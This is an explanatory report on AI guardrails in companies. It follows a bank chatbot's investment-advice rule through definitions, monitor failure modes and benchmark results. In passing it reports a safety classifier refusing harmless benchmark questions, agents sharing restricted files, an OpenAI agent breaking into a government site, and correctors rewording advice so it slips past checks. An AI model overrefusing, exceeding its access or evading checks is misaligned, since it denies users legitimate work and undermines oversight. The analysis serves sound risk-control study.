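# AI guardrails in organisations: what they control and why they cannot guarantee safety, fairness or compliance

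## What an AI guardrail is and why companies use one

An AI guardrail is a constraint that an organisation places on an AI tool's inputs, outputs or actions to keep them within the organisation's own policies. It is typically software that checks a customer's question before it reaches the tool, or the tool's answer before it reaches the customer, and blocks anything the policies forbid.

The Dutch bank ING began using guardrails of this kind on a customer chatbot in September 2023. According to McKinsey's *Banking on innovation*, a joint team from the bank and the consulting firm built it in seven weeks. The chatbot retrieved relevant material from the bank's data stores, ranked possible answers by helpfulness, and offered the customer a choice when several looked useful. The guardrails ran after these steps, before any answer went out. Some were specific to ING, such as those meant to keep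 the chatbot from giving advice on mortgages and investment products. The bank's risk staff took part in the work from the start. On testing days the chatbot served 10% of the Dutch customers who used the support chat in the mobile app. ING has since introduced such chatbots in several countries and automated 75% of customer queries, Computer Weekly reports.

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in response to text. ING is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, often one that somebody else built. Its company policy is the set of written rules on what its AI tools may and may not say or do, such as "no advice on investment products". The chatbot only answers, while an agent also acts through other software, for example by running commands or sending payments. If ING let its chatbot move a customer's savings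 into a fund, the bank would need rules about transactions as well as wording.

Banks add checks even to a model chosen for its good behaviour, partly because a deployer controls rather little of the model itself. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) divides the life of an AI system into five stages and leaves two of them, basic design and data gathering, mainly to the developers of the underlying models. Banks make their decisions later, when they adopt a model, deploy it and use its output. The other reason is that a language model may give different answers to the same question on different days, so nobody at the bank can read and approve all its answers in advance, but the bank can check each one as it appears.

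### McKinsey's definition and its disclaimer

McKinsey's *What are AI guardrails?* gives the definition that many companies will meet first: guardrails are systems designed to ensure that a company's AI tools "work in alignment with organizational standards, policies, and values". Because the company sets those standards itself, a guardrail can work exactly as intended and still enforce a poor policy.

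McKinsey explains the name by comparing AI guardrails to highway barriers, which keep vehicles from veering off the road but do not eliminate injuries and deaths. Similarly, AI guardrails do not guarantee that a system will be "completely safe, fair, compliant, and ethical". McKinsey therefore recommends using them alongside other measures, such as testing, monitoring software and what it calls AI trust frameworks.

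McKinsey also sells guardrail software. The same page recommends a product called Iguazio by McKinsey, which it says reduces the risks of privacy breaches, bias, invented facts and intellectual property infringement, and ING's guardrails came out of tools from McKinsey's AI division. Because a seller has an incentive to promise more than this, the disclaimer carries some weight, but the firm's account of the benefits deserves more caution. Elsewhere on the page, McKinsey writes that "hallucination guardrails" *ensure* that content is free of wrong or misleading information (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact). That is close to the guarantee McKinsey disclaims.

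The highway comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an AI guardrail has to recognise what it is meant to stop. A steel barrier works by physical contact, but a guardrail against investment advice must identify that advice however it is worded. It can miss advice or flag text that isn't advice. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, use the same image and add that the barriers "don't slow the car down". That is true on a road, but an AI guardrail can block an ordinary question by mistaking it for a forbidden one.

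### A narrow and a wide sense

People use "guardrail" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is a check around a model, such as the last step in ING's chatbot. In the wide sense, it is a management practice, such as training staff or appointing someone to answer for the company's use of AI. Krantz and Jonker use the term to cover policies, technical controls and monitoring. The Association of Banks in Singapore defines guardrails even more broadly, as guidelines and processes that act as a safety net. Only one of its nine approaches, "filtering and control", closely resembles ING's check. The others include governance and training, human review, user consent, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

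Australia offers the clearest example of the wide sense, and one in which the vocabulary has changed several times in two years. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) consists of ten voluntary guardrails for any organisation that develops or deploys AI. In the department's *The 10 guardrails*, the full list runs as follows:

- set up an accountability process;
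- manage risks;
- protect systems and govern data;
- test models and monitor them in use;
- enable human control;
- tell people when they are dealing with AI;
- give those affected a way to challenge outcomes;
- share information along the supply chain;
- keep records that let third parties assess compliance;
- engage with stakeholders.

None of these is itself a filter on a chatbot's answers, but a filter could be one of the controls a company puts in place under the risk guardrail.

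Also in September 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) traces the proposal's history. It offered three legal options: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law, or writing a new AI act for the whole economy. The government received more than 300 responses, and industry argued that binding rules could hold back productivity and innovation. In December 2025, the government published a National AI Plan instead and declined to proceed with the mandatory guardrails "at this time". The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a major reversal.

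The department had already condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "practices" in October 2025, as an official explains in the video that accompanies its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The six practices in the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. "Practices" is arguably a better word than "guardrails" for the original ten as well.

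Australia has since returned to binding rules in another form. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-statistics site, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and legislated standards with financial penalties (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The planned standards include prompt reporting of incidents and independent evaluation of models. They would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to a bank that only deploys a chatbot.

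From here on, "guardrail" has the narrow sense unless stated otherwise. Using one word for both senses makes them easy to confuse, but an organisation can have one kind of guardrail without the other. It can adopt every practice on the Australian list and still run a chatbot that recommends shares to pensioners, or it can run an excellent filter with nobody in charge of it.

### A guardrail as one control among several

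Risk managers already have a general term, "control", that covers both senses. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines on risk management, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", according to the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Control*. Processes, policies, devices and practices all qualify. A note to the definition adds: "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." The wording may change, since a revision of the standard had reached committee draft stage by March 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/CD 31000*.

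On this definition a guardrail is a control, and so are a training course and a human reviewer. Under the definition and its note, a measure counts as a control because of its purpose, and whether it works has to be tested separately. A company that reports having guardrails "in place" has told its board only that it has measures intended to control risk, not that they work. The risk that remains after all the controls have taken effect is called residual risk, and the company has to live with it.

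Guardrails differ from the other controls mainly in where they act. Training changes the model itself and what it tends to produce, whereas a guardrail acts on the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. However, the Association of Banks in Singapore counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small set of examples) among its technical guardrails. It recommends fine-tuning only for the riskiest or most complex uses because of the cost, and a deployer can fine-tune only models whose internal settings it can adjust.

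A governance framework sets out who writes the policy, who approves a new use of AI and who is responsible when something goes wrong. A guardrail carries out one part of what those people decide. The law binds the company, not the chatbot. *Keep Australians safe*, part of Australia's National AI Plan, cites a Treasury review which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products and services as for traditional ones. Those protections apply whether or not the seller installed a filter.

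Human review is the hardest of these to separate from a guardrail, because an employee who reads each draft answer and can hold it back also stands outside the model and can stop an output. The Association of Banks in Singapore lists human review as a "process guardrail". McKinsey places people after the automatic checks, where they look at flagged or ambiguous cases that call for human reasoning. This distinction is worth keeping because software applies the same check to every message at any hour, but buying more of it will not give a company a person's ability to notice a case that the policy's drafters never thought of.

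Three cases do not fit neatly into these distinctions. For each one, it helps to ask what happens if the model produces the forbidden output anyway.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before every conversation, is often a cheap and useful control, but it is not a guardrail in the narrow sense. A bank might use one to tell the model not to recommend investments. Such instructions resemble a guardrail, and the Association of Banks in Singapore classes them under filtering and control, but they work only when the model follows them. If the model recommends a fund anyway, the system prompt cannot stop the recommendation from reaching the customer.

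A spending limit, by contrast, is a guardrail, and a rather good one. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers and sets its payment software to refuse any transfer above 500 euros. The limit uses no AI and inspects no language, and the company may have had it for years to restrain its own employees. But it constrains the agent's actions from outside, so a payment above the limit fails whatever the agent produces.

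The last case is a rule in the staff handbook that staff must not paste client data into a chatbot. The rule constrains people but does not change the tool, and an employee can break it without anyone noticing. It is a company policy, which counts as a guardrail only in the wide sense. If the company adds software that scans each message for account numbers and blocks those that contain them, the rule also has a guardrail in the narrow sense, but only for the kinds of client data that the software can detect.

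### What companies want from guardrails

The most obvious reason companies use guardrails is to reduce harmful outputs. McKinsey lists toxic, biased and inaccurate content among the things that guardrails can filter out before it reaches a customer. Companies also use guardrails to protect privacy. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of a call centre that uses them to remove personal details from summaries of its conversations with customers. Companies also want a chatbot to keep to its purpose and sound consistently like the brand it represents, and McKinsey has a separate category for this, "alignment guardrails".

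The last reason companies use guardrails is to have evidence of how they control their AI systems. A regulator or auditor who asks how a bank controls its chatbot will want more than an assurance that staff are careful. Guardrail software can log each check and correction, which fits the Australian guardrail on keeping records that third parties can assess. However, the log identifies only the problems the guardrail caught. If the guardrail mistakes an improper answer for a proper one, the log either records it as a message that passed or doesn't record it at all.

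McKinsey also claims broader business benefits, such as customer trust, lower legal costs and an advantage in recruiting staff. These are plausible, but its explainer supports them with the example of the ING chatbot and gives no figures, so they are best read as reasons companies give for buying guardrails, not as measured results.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A guardrail that sorts messages into allowed and forbidden can fail in two ways. It can let through a message the policy forbids, called a missed violation (or false negative), or block a message the policy permits, called a false alarm (or false positive).

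Customers who use AWS's guardrail software can name a topic that their chatbot should avoid and define it in up to 200 characters, with up to five sample phrases, according to the manual page *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. For a topic called "Investment Advice", AWS suggests a definition that covers any inquiry, guidance or recommendation about managing or allocating money or assets to earn a return or reach a financial objective. One of the sample phrases is "Should I invest in gold?"

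Suppose a bank adopts this definition, and a customer asks how much to set aside each month to have 3,000 euros by the summer. The question fits the definition because it is about allocating money to reach a financial objective, so the guardrail may well block it. Few banks would want to forbid an answer, so this would be a false alarm. Another customer mentions an aunt who sold her bonds and bought into a property fund, and asks whether she was wise. The chatbot answers that she was, and that many people of the customer's age are doing the same. The customer didn't ask for advice and the reply isn't phrased as a recommendation, but it amounts to one. A guardrail could easily let it through, which would be a missed violation.

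The bank cannot write the savings question into the definition as an exception, because AWS instructs customers not to define topics by exceptions. It can narrow the definition so that fewer innocent questions fit it, but fewer disguised recommendations will probably fit it too. With any given software, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, so the bank has to decide which mistake is worse for its business. A missed violation may leave a customer with losses and the bank with a complaint to answer. A false alarm gives the customer a stock refusal, which is a minor problem if it happens once but a larger one if a chatbot handles most of the bank's queries. AWS lets customers set a guardrail to report what it detects without blocking anything, so the bank can look for false alarms before they affect customers. Finding missed violations takes more work, because somebody has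 to read the messages that the guardrail didn't flag.

Both errors are defined by the company's policy, not by harm. Suppose the bank's policy forbids investment advice but has no rule on debt, and the chatbot talks a customer into a ruinous loan. A guardrail that passes the conversation has made neither error, because it has applied the policy correctly.

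## How a written company policy becomes an automatic check

Companies write their policies for people, who use judgement to fill the gaps. Software needs a specific question about a message or an action that it can answer with yes or no, or at least a score. Turning a policy into such questions takes several steps, and at nearly every step someone at the company or its software supplier has to decide something the policy leaves open. For example, few people at a bank could say exactly what its rule against personal investment advice covers, even though almost everyone there would agree with it.

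### The investment-advice rule, step by step

The rule starts from the value that customers should not lose money on products that do not suit them. The bank could serve that value by having its chatbot ask about income, debts and plans before recommending anything, as a human adviser does, or by allowing recommendations with a warning attached. Suppose it instead chooses the most cautious option and writes "do not give personal investment advice". This policy already falls short of the value, because a customer who has put all her savings into one company's shares and asks whether that is wise will get no answer, when a warning would protect her better.

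Staff must then turn the sentence into a testable rule. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, split a rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the answer it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). The bank's sentence is vague on all three. The trigger could be a customer's question about investing or any answer that touches on an investment. Only the wider reading clearly covers the customer who asked whether an aunt was wise to buy into a property fund. On scope, staff must decide whether "advice" includes a comparison of two funds' past returns, and whether advice is "personal" when the customer has revealed nothing about her circumstances. The only effect in the sentence is a prohibition, but Liu and colleagues also recognise rules that permit, disclose, withhold, require a condition first or route the customer elsewhere. The bank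 probably expects some of these effects, such as stating a fund's fees on request and offering an appointment with an adviser, but its sentence mentions none of them.

A testable version of the rule might prohibit answers that recommend buying, selling or holding a particular product, or that call that product suitable for the customer, but allow plain descriptions of fees and risks. Two employees could apply this version and mostly agree. However, it is narrower than the original. It allows "Shares always beat a savings account in the long run" because the sentence names no particular product, though that claim may lead customers to move more money than a remark about one fund would.

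Even a detailed policy leaves room for disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* is a useful test because it had models apply the social network Bluesky's long moderation policy.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two models cited similar rules when they reached the same decision, but very different rules when they disagreed. Human annotators who judged the disagreements agreed only weakly on which model had decided better, scoring 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure doesn't cover easy posts, but disputed cases are the ones that test a rule's wording. If two compliance officers read the bank's rule differently, software can apply only one of the readings, and somebody has to choose it.

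The developers also choose a technique for the check and decide what text it receives. For example, if a chatbot answers "Yes, that's what I would do", this is investment advice if the customer has just proposed buying a fund, but harmless if she has proposed changing her password. A check that receives only the chatbot's answer cannot distinguish the two cases. Sending it the whole conversation helps, but makes each message slower and more expensive to check.

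The check returns a label or a score, and the bank decides what happens next. For example, a draft answer might read, "The fund charges 0.2% a year and would suit you well." If the bank blocks it, the customer gets a stock refusal and doesn't learn the fee, even though the policy allows the bank to disclose it. The bank could keep the first half and delete the rest, but the edited answer would need its own check. An employee could decide instead, but the customer is waiting in a live chat, so the bank can refer only a small share of messages to a person. If the check returns a score, the bank must also choose the threshold for acting on it, which sets the balance between missed violations and false alarms.

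Finally, the system writes a log entry. A useful entry contains the message, the verdict, what the system did, and the versions of the policy and the check in force at the time. Without the versions, an auditor who finds a strange decision from February cannot tell whether the guardrail made a mistake or correctly applied a rule that the bank rewrote in March. A score alone, such as 0.83 for "investment advice", doesn't show the auditor which words produced it.

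### How each kind of check works and fails

The oldest technique is a list of words or patterns. It works far better for account numbers, which have a fixed format, than for advice. A list containing "invest" blocks "we have invested in a new app" but allows "your aunt was wise", which could be advice in context. Wu and Gong (2026), of the software company Atlassian, tested such a list in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. It searched the actions of office agents for sums of money, low percentages and words such as "salary", "pricing" and "breach". Of its alarms, 96% were correct, but it found only 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong built the list as a simple reference point, so commercial products that also draw on company data may do better.

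A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Developers label many texts as allowed or forbidden, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. It can then recognise advice in wording that no list contains. But because the classifier learns the policy from these examples, when the bank changes a rule, somebody has to label new ones and train it again. A classifier can also make serious mistakes on material unlike its examples. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a safety classifier attached to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that refused all 27 harmless reasoning questions in a pilot set. Explaining in the system prompt that the questions came from a benchmark made no difference. A deployer that rents such a model gets the supplier's classifier with it, which may block requests that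 the deployer's own policy allows.

A judge model receives the policy text and the message, and returns a verdict. It is the most flexible of these checks because the bank can change a rule by editing a sentence. But it is slower and more expensive than a word list, and its verdict depends on how the model interprets the policy.

Many companies also put their rules in the system prompt, where they work only if the model follows them. Models can also be inconsistent about what they refuse. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four small models by sending them the same prompts under different random settings. Each model refused in some runs and complied in others for 18–28% of the prompts. Those responses came from the models' safety training, not from a deployer's instructions, and larger models may be more consistent.

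A company can add permission rules for agents. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes each request by who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects and in what context. Software checks the request against the rules and permits or refuses it, or adds a requirement such as getting a person's approval. A bank could let its agent read a customer's balance but not order shares. Like a spending limit, this rule works without interpreting language, because the agent must call a particular function to place an order. The rule covers only actions that go through the software, so an agent that cannot buy shares can still tell the customer to buy them.

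### McKinsey's four components and its claim about determinism

McKinsey divides a guardrail into four components. The checker scans the content for problems, and the corrector rewrites what the checker flags. The rail repeats both steps until the text passes or reaches a set limit on corrections, and keeps the log. The guard starts and coordinates the rails, gathers their results and delivers the final message.

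In the bank's case, the checker would flag "would suit you well", the corrector would remove it, and the rail would send the shortened answer back to the checker. A separate rail might look for personal data at the same time. The bank still has to decide what happens to an answer that reaches the correction limit and fails again. Blocking it is the safer default, but somebody has to configure that. The loop stops when the checker finds nothing to flag, even if the answer still doesn't comply. For example, a corrector might change "would suit you well" to "customers like you often choose it", which may pass the checker but still gives the same advice.

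McKinsey also writes that most guardrails are "fully deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but it offers no count to support "most". The description fits word lists and permission rules as long as they and the records they use stay the same, and it roughly fits a trained classifier with fixed settings. It does not fit judge models, even though McKinsey includes language models among the techniques for building guardrails.

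A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero is the usual but incomplete remedy for inconsistent verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the versions of four judge models, set the temperature to zero and ran the same comparisons ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the test. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* reports that current Claude models reject the temperature setting, so some deployers can't use this remedy.

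Ayyagari's judges chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from applying a policy. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) comes closer to compliance work. It asked 14 commercial deployments to assess documents about blood glucose meters, sending identical requests five times on each of two days, and the deployments did not reproduce their assessments. The comparison covered reasons and quoted passages as well as verdicts, so two runs could differ without the verdict changing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed when it reran a judge unchanged. However, it had chosen two closely matched models, and it cautions that judges which classify texts need separate measurement. Newer judges need the same test, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5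 each grade the same 52 submissions four times to see how often the grades agree.

None of these figures is the flip rate of a bank's advice check, but the bank can easily measure it by running the same logged messages through the check several times.

Determinism lets developers reproduce an error and confirm that they have fixed it, but it doesn't make the verdict right. A word list that wrongly passes "your aunt was wise" will pass it every time, and anyone who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it. The service as a whole can still be unpredictable, because the guardrail checks the chatbot's answer, which can vary. A customer who asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday may get a refusal only on Monday, even though the guardrail worked correctly both times.

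### Losses in interpretation

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well models apply a written policy. It is a benchmark of 1,000 conversations from ten areas such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, 3,000 in all. The model under test receives a conversation and a policy and must list every rule the conversation breaks.

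At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 rules, each independent of the others. One such rule might be "Do not recommend a particular fund." The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and its policies average about 29 rules. A bank might permit recommendations to customers who have signed an advisory agreement, but require a risk warning with each one. The hardest level rewrites the policy in invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training. The closest equivalent in a real company is probably a policy full of in-house categories unfamiliar to outsiders.

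The scores below are the percentage of cases in which a model listed every correct rule and no others. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is a model that OpenAI built to apply policies written by its users.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
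| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten general-purpose models on the benchmark's main score, which also gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at two of the levels.

GPT-5.5's 46% failure rate under simple policies is the share of conversations in which it did not list the broken rules exactly, not the share of violations it would let through. The average conversation breaks between five and seven rules. A judge that finds five out of six fails the exact-match test, but a guardrail that used it would still block the message. A less strict measure counts the rules that GPT-5.5 missed or wrongly added, as a share of all the rules on either its list or the correct one. That share was 10.3% at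 the easiest level, 15.3% at the middle one and 30.8% at the hardest. The exact list still matters to a corrector, which has to know what to repair, and to an auditor, who wants the log to name the right rule.

Models often made mistakes by matching words in the conversation to words in a rule without checking who had made a claim or whether the chatbot had denied it. A judge that works this way could flag "I can't tell you that this fund is a good choice". Another common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though other parts of the conversation ruled it out.

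In the table's most encouraging result, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. However, that version of the test supplied the relevant context for each rule, already organised. In a company, whoever maintains the policy would have to do that work. Checking 29 rules separately also costs more than checking them together.

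Companies can draw only limited conclusions from Zhang and colleagues' test. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies. Specialists reviewed a sample and agreed with over 90% of the labels, but nobody compared the models with trained compliance staff on the same task. The conversations also contain far more violations than a bank would expect in ordinary traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

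*AdaGuard* (2026) tests whether a judge can separate safe from unsafe cases under a user-defined policy, which SafePyramid's main scores do not measure directly. In a test called AdaptiveSafety, an older model, GPT-5.2, caught 93.8% of the unsafe cases, but about three in ten of the cases it flagged were safe. AdaGuard-8B, a much smaller model trained for the task, was more accurate overall but caught only 82.2% of the unsafe cases. Difficulty also varies greatly between tests. GPT-5.2 identified the exact set of broken rules in 52.7% of cases on AdaptiveSafety and 82.9% on another benchmark, DynaBench, which includes simple rules such as a ban on emojis.

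### When several rules apply to one answer

A customer can ask a bank's chatbot several things at once that the bank's policy treats differently. For example, a customer might write, "What do your two index funds charge, and which is better for me if I retire in three years?" The policy allows the chatbot to state the fees but not to choose a fund for the customer, and it might also require the chatbot to offer an appointment with an adviser. It would therefore be wrong for the chatbot to refuse the whole request or to answer all of it.

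Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, COPAL, from questions like this. They generated 30 fictional companies with 882 policy rules in total, gave nine models each company's rules in the system prompt, and asked 900 questions to which several rules applied. For each question they wrote a "handling contract", which lists what the answer must contain and what it must avoid. An answer counts as an error if it omits anything required or includes anything forbidden. For the question about index funds, the contract would require the answer to give the fees and offer an appointment, and would forbid a recommendation.

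For five of the models, Liu and colleagues also split each question into simpler ones that involved a single rule. Depending on the model, the error rate was 2.4% to 4.2% on the simpler questions and 15.9% to 49.3% on the originals. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the longest questions produced about as many errors as the shortest. The number of rules doesn't seem to explain it either, because questions involving several unrelated rules had an error rate of only 1.3%. Errors become common when one rule limits what another allows. For most of the models, the hardest questions were those where the chatbot had to meet a condition first, such as verifying a customer's identity before giving out details.

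The questions were designed to be hard, though. When Liu and colleagues had a model write questions from the raw policies, without their method for finding awkward combinations, two test models made errors on 4.0% of them, compared with 31.9% when the full method was used. COPAL is therefore useful for finding weaknesses before customers do, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often customers will encounter them.

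Liu and colleagues also examined real traffic. People labelled 1,000 exchanges from the deployed chatbots of one unnamed company, and 476 involved more than one policy. The chatbots got 29.0% of these wrong, compared with 9.4% of the exchanges that involved a single policy. This is better evidence of an everyday problem than the benchmark, although it comes from one company and the multi-policy exchanges may have differed in other ways. The researchers also put 30 COPAL questions to each of three public chatbots, run by the US cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. They chose those questions to expose failures, so the result does not show how often the chatbots get residents' questions wrong.

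These failures all came from chatbots that had instructions but no guardrail to catch their mistakes. Liu and colleagues' audit of the judge model is the part of their work most relevant to guardrails. They took 200 answers that people had already labelled, 115 of them wrong, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to find the errors. It found 80 when given the handling contract for each question, but 30 when given only the company's full policy. A bank cannot write a contract for every question before customers ask it, so a judge model in daily use is closer to the second condition, in which Gemini missed almost three-quarters of the errors. A stronger model may do better, but choosing one involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In the same audit, GPT-5.5 caught all 115 wrong answers but also flagged 38 of the 85 good ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only two good answers but missed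 32 wrong ones.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Some violations cannot be detected from the text alone. Suppose the bank allows its chatbot to recommend funds only to customers with an advisory agreement. Whether the same sentence breaks the policy then depends on the customer, so the check also needs the bank's records.

Wu and Gong tested agents on cases of this type. In one, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three blandly named files, a "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only human resources and management may see, but nothing the agent can read marks the file as restricted. Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases and 60 harmless ones and ran five models on all of them, which gave 300 risky runs.

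Without the policy, the agents committed a violation in 286 of the 300 runs. When Wu and Gong put a few paragraphs of the company's general rules in the prompt, the number fell to 122. The improvement varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 15 of its 60 risky cases, and the small GPT-5.4 nano in 51. The agents could not tell from the rules which file was restricted, so the models that improved were probably holding back whenever a request looked sensitive. The scoring counts violations and would not penalise an agent for refusing a harmless request, so the agents that broke fewer rules may also have done less useful work.

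Wu and Gong built the cases to hide the deciding fact, and they told the agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. The starting figure of 95% is therefore not an estimate of how often office agents break rules. A more cautious prompt would probably have produced fewer violations.

To fix this, they gave the check access to the company's records. Before an agent shares a file, their program, Sentinel, applies the action to a temporary copy of the records and tests whether the result would break any of seven coded rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel classified 93.0% of runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the word patterns, but it still missed 37 violations. It also depended heavily on complete records. A separate simulation used only the violations Sentinel could catch with complete records. Removing a tenth of the entries at random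 cut its detection rate to 87% on average, and removing half cut it to 52%. At the bank, an out-of-date register of advisory agreements could therefore cause the check to miss violations, just as a badly worded rule could.

### Telling a model the rule or enforcing it in code

A company can give a written rule to the model or build it into software that the model's output must pass through. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 real security incidents from the financial sector. Two models drafted a response plan for each incident by choosing from five actions, such as collecting evidence or resetting administrators' passwords. Two of the actions, isolating a computer and restoring one, needed approval. A plan broke the rules if it included either without a record of approval.

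Each model drafted one set of plans without the rules and another with the rules in its prompt. Adding the rules reduced the share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation from 54% to 47%, which Barbieri and colleagues regard as a borderline effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 36% to 87%. The researchers do not establish why the same text had such different effects. A company that tested the prompt on GPT-5.2 and then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have ended up with many more plans that broke the rules, even if it kept the same prompt.

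Barbieri and colleagues then passed the plans through a program that checks each action against the rules. The program removed 466 unapproved actions without removing any step that human analysts had taken in the same incident. The researchers decided against using a judge model because its verdicts could vary and would themselves need auditing.

The program succeeded partly by definition, because the rules it enforced also defined what counted as a violation. Of the 466 actions it removed, 431 were proposals to restore a computer. That step never appears in the analysts' recorded work, so removing it could not count as losing one of their steps. Some of the removed actions may have been acceptable in practice, since the published records do not include the institution's approval logs. The program can also hold an action for a person to approve instead of removing it, which seems more sensible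 when the plan is going to an analyst anyway. The test came from one institution, and only the two approval rules were ever triggered. Even so, it supports preferring code when a rule concerns a definite action and the necessary facts are on record.

Investment advice is harder to treat this way, because a chatbot composes its sentences instead of choosing them from a list of five. The bank could restrict it to replies approved by the compliance department for any question about investments, which would keep improvised recommendations out of those replies. But the software would first have to recognise which questions are about investments, including the one about the aunt, and the bank would again need a classifier or a judge model for that.

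## The difference between reducing a risk and guaranteeing an outcome

Suppose the bank gives its investment-advice rule to a judge model, tests the result and tells its board, "Our guardrails keep the chatbot compliant." The board could take that sentence in three ways.

A guarantee means that no violation occurs in any case it covers, so a single violation would prove it false. The 500-euro spending limit supports a guarantee for transfers through the payment software, but not for payments by other routes.

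A statistical assurance is a claim that the violation rate is below a stated bound under stated conditions. A bank might claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers break its policy, as long as customers keep asking the kinds of questions they asked last spring. That claim could still be true if one answer broke the policy.

Reducing a risk means only that fewer violations occur with the guardrail than without it, though the reduction can be very large. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that a small language model answered 73.2% of 720 prompts labelled harmful. When Jev, a model that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, filtered the prompts first, the share answered fell to 2.4%. This is strong evidence of a reduction on those prompts, but it sets no upper limit on the share of harmful prompts that would be answered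 if, for example, a bank's customers used the system.

The board will probably take the sentence as a guarantee, but the bank's tests usually support only the claim that the risk is lower. To make it a statistical assurance, the bank would have to add a number, a confidence level and the conditions under which it holds.

### Reasonable assurance and its limitations

Accountants and auditors have long used the term "reasonable assurance" for the high but not absolute confidence that controls can give. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published its first framework for internal control in 1992. The current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), defines internal control as a process that provides "reasonable assurance" that a company will achieve its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance.

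COSO writes that internal control "is not a panacea" and does not ensure success. It also says that reasonable assurance doesn't mean internal control will fail often, because controls overlap and employees notice problems in their daily work. COSO attaches no percentage to "reasonable". A company's managers judge whether assurance is reasonable, and statistics can support their judgement, but it isn't a statistical bound.

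COSO lists six limitations that rule out absolute assurance, and all six apply to AI guardrails. One is that a company sets its objectives before it designs any controls, and those objectives may be unsuitable. If managers judge a chatbot team by how few customers get refusals, the team can succeed by loosening the guardrail, which then misses more violations.

The people who write the rule, label the training examples and choose the threshold can also make mistakes or be biased. If a compliance officer labels the reply about the aunt's property fund as small talk, that label trains the classifier to pass similar replies, and the classifier may repeat the mistake thousands of times.

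A guardrail can break down because of a simple error. For example, if someone forgets to renew the credentials that the chatbot uses to reach the guardrail, the software may send answers out unchecked instead of holding them. Length limits can also leave content unchecked. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the ride-hailing company Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. Uber rejects the roughly 2.1% of production prompts that exceed the guardrail's length limit, but another company might let such prompts through without a check.

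Managers can override a control. During a product launch, an executive tired of complaints about refusals might order the team to have the guardrail log violations without blocking them, so customers would still receive them. Uber makes a quiet override harder by requiring an independent person to review each new policy before it takes effect, but a senior enough manager may be able to override the reviewer too.

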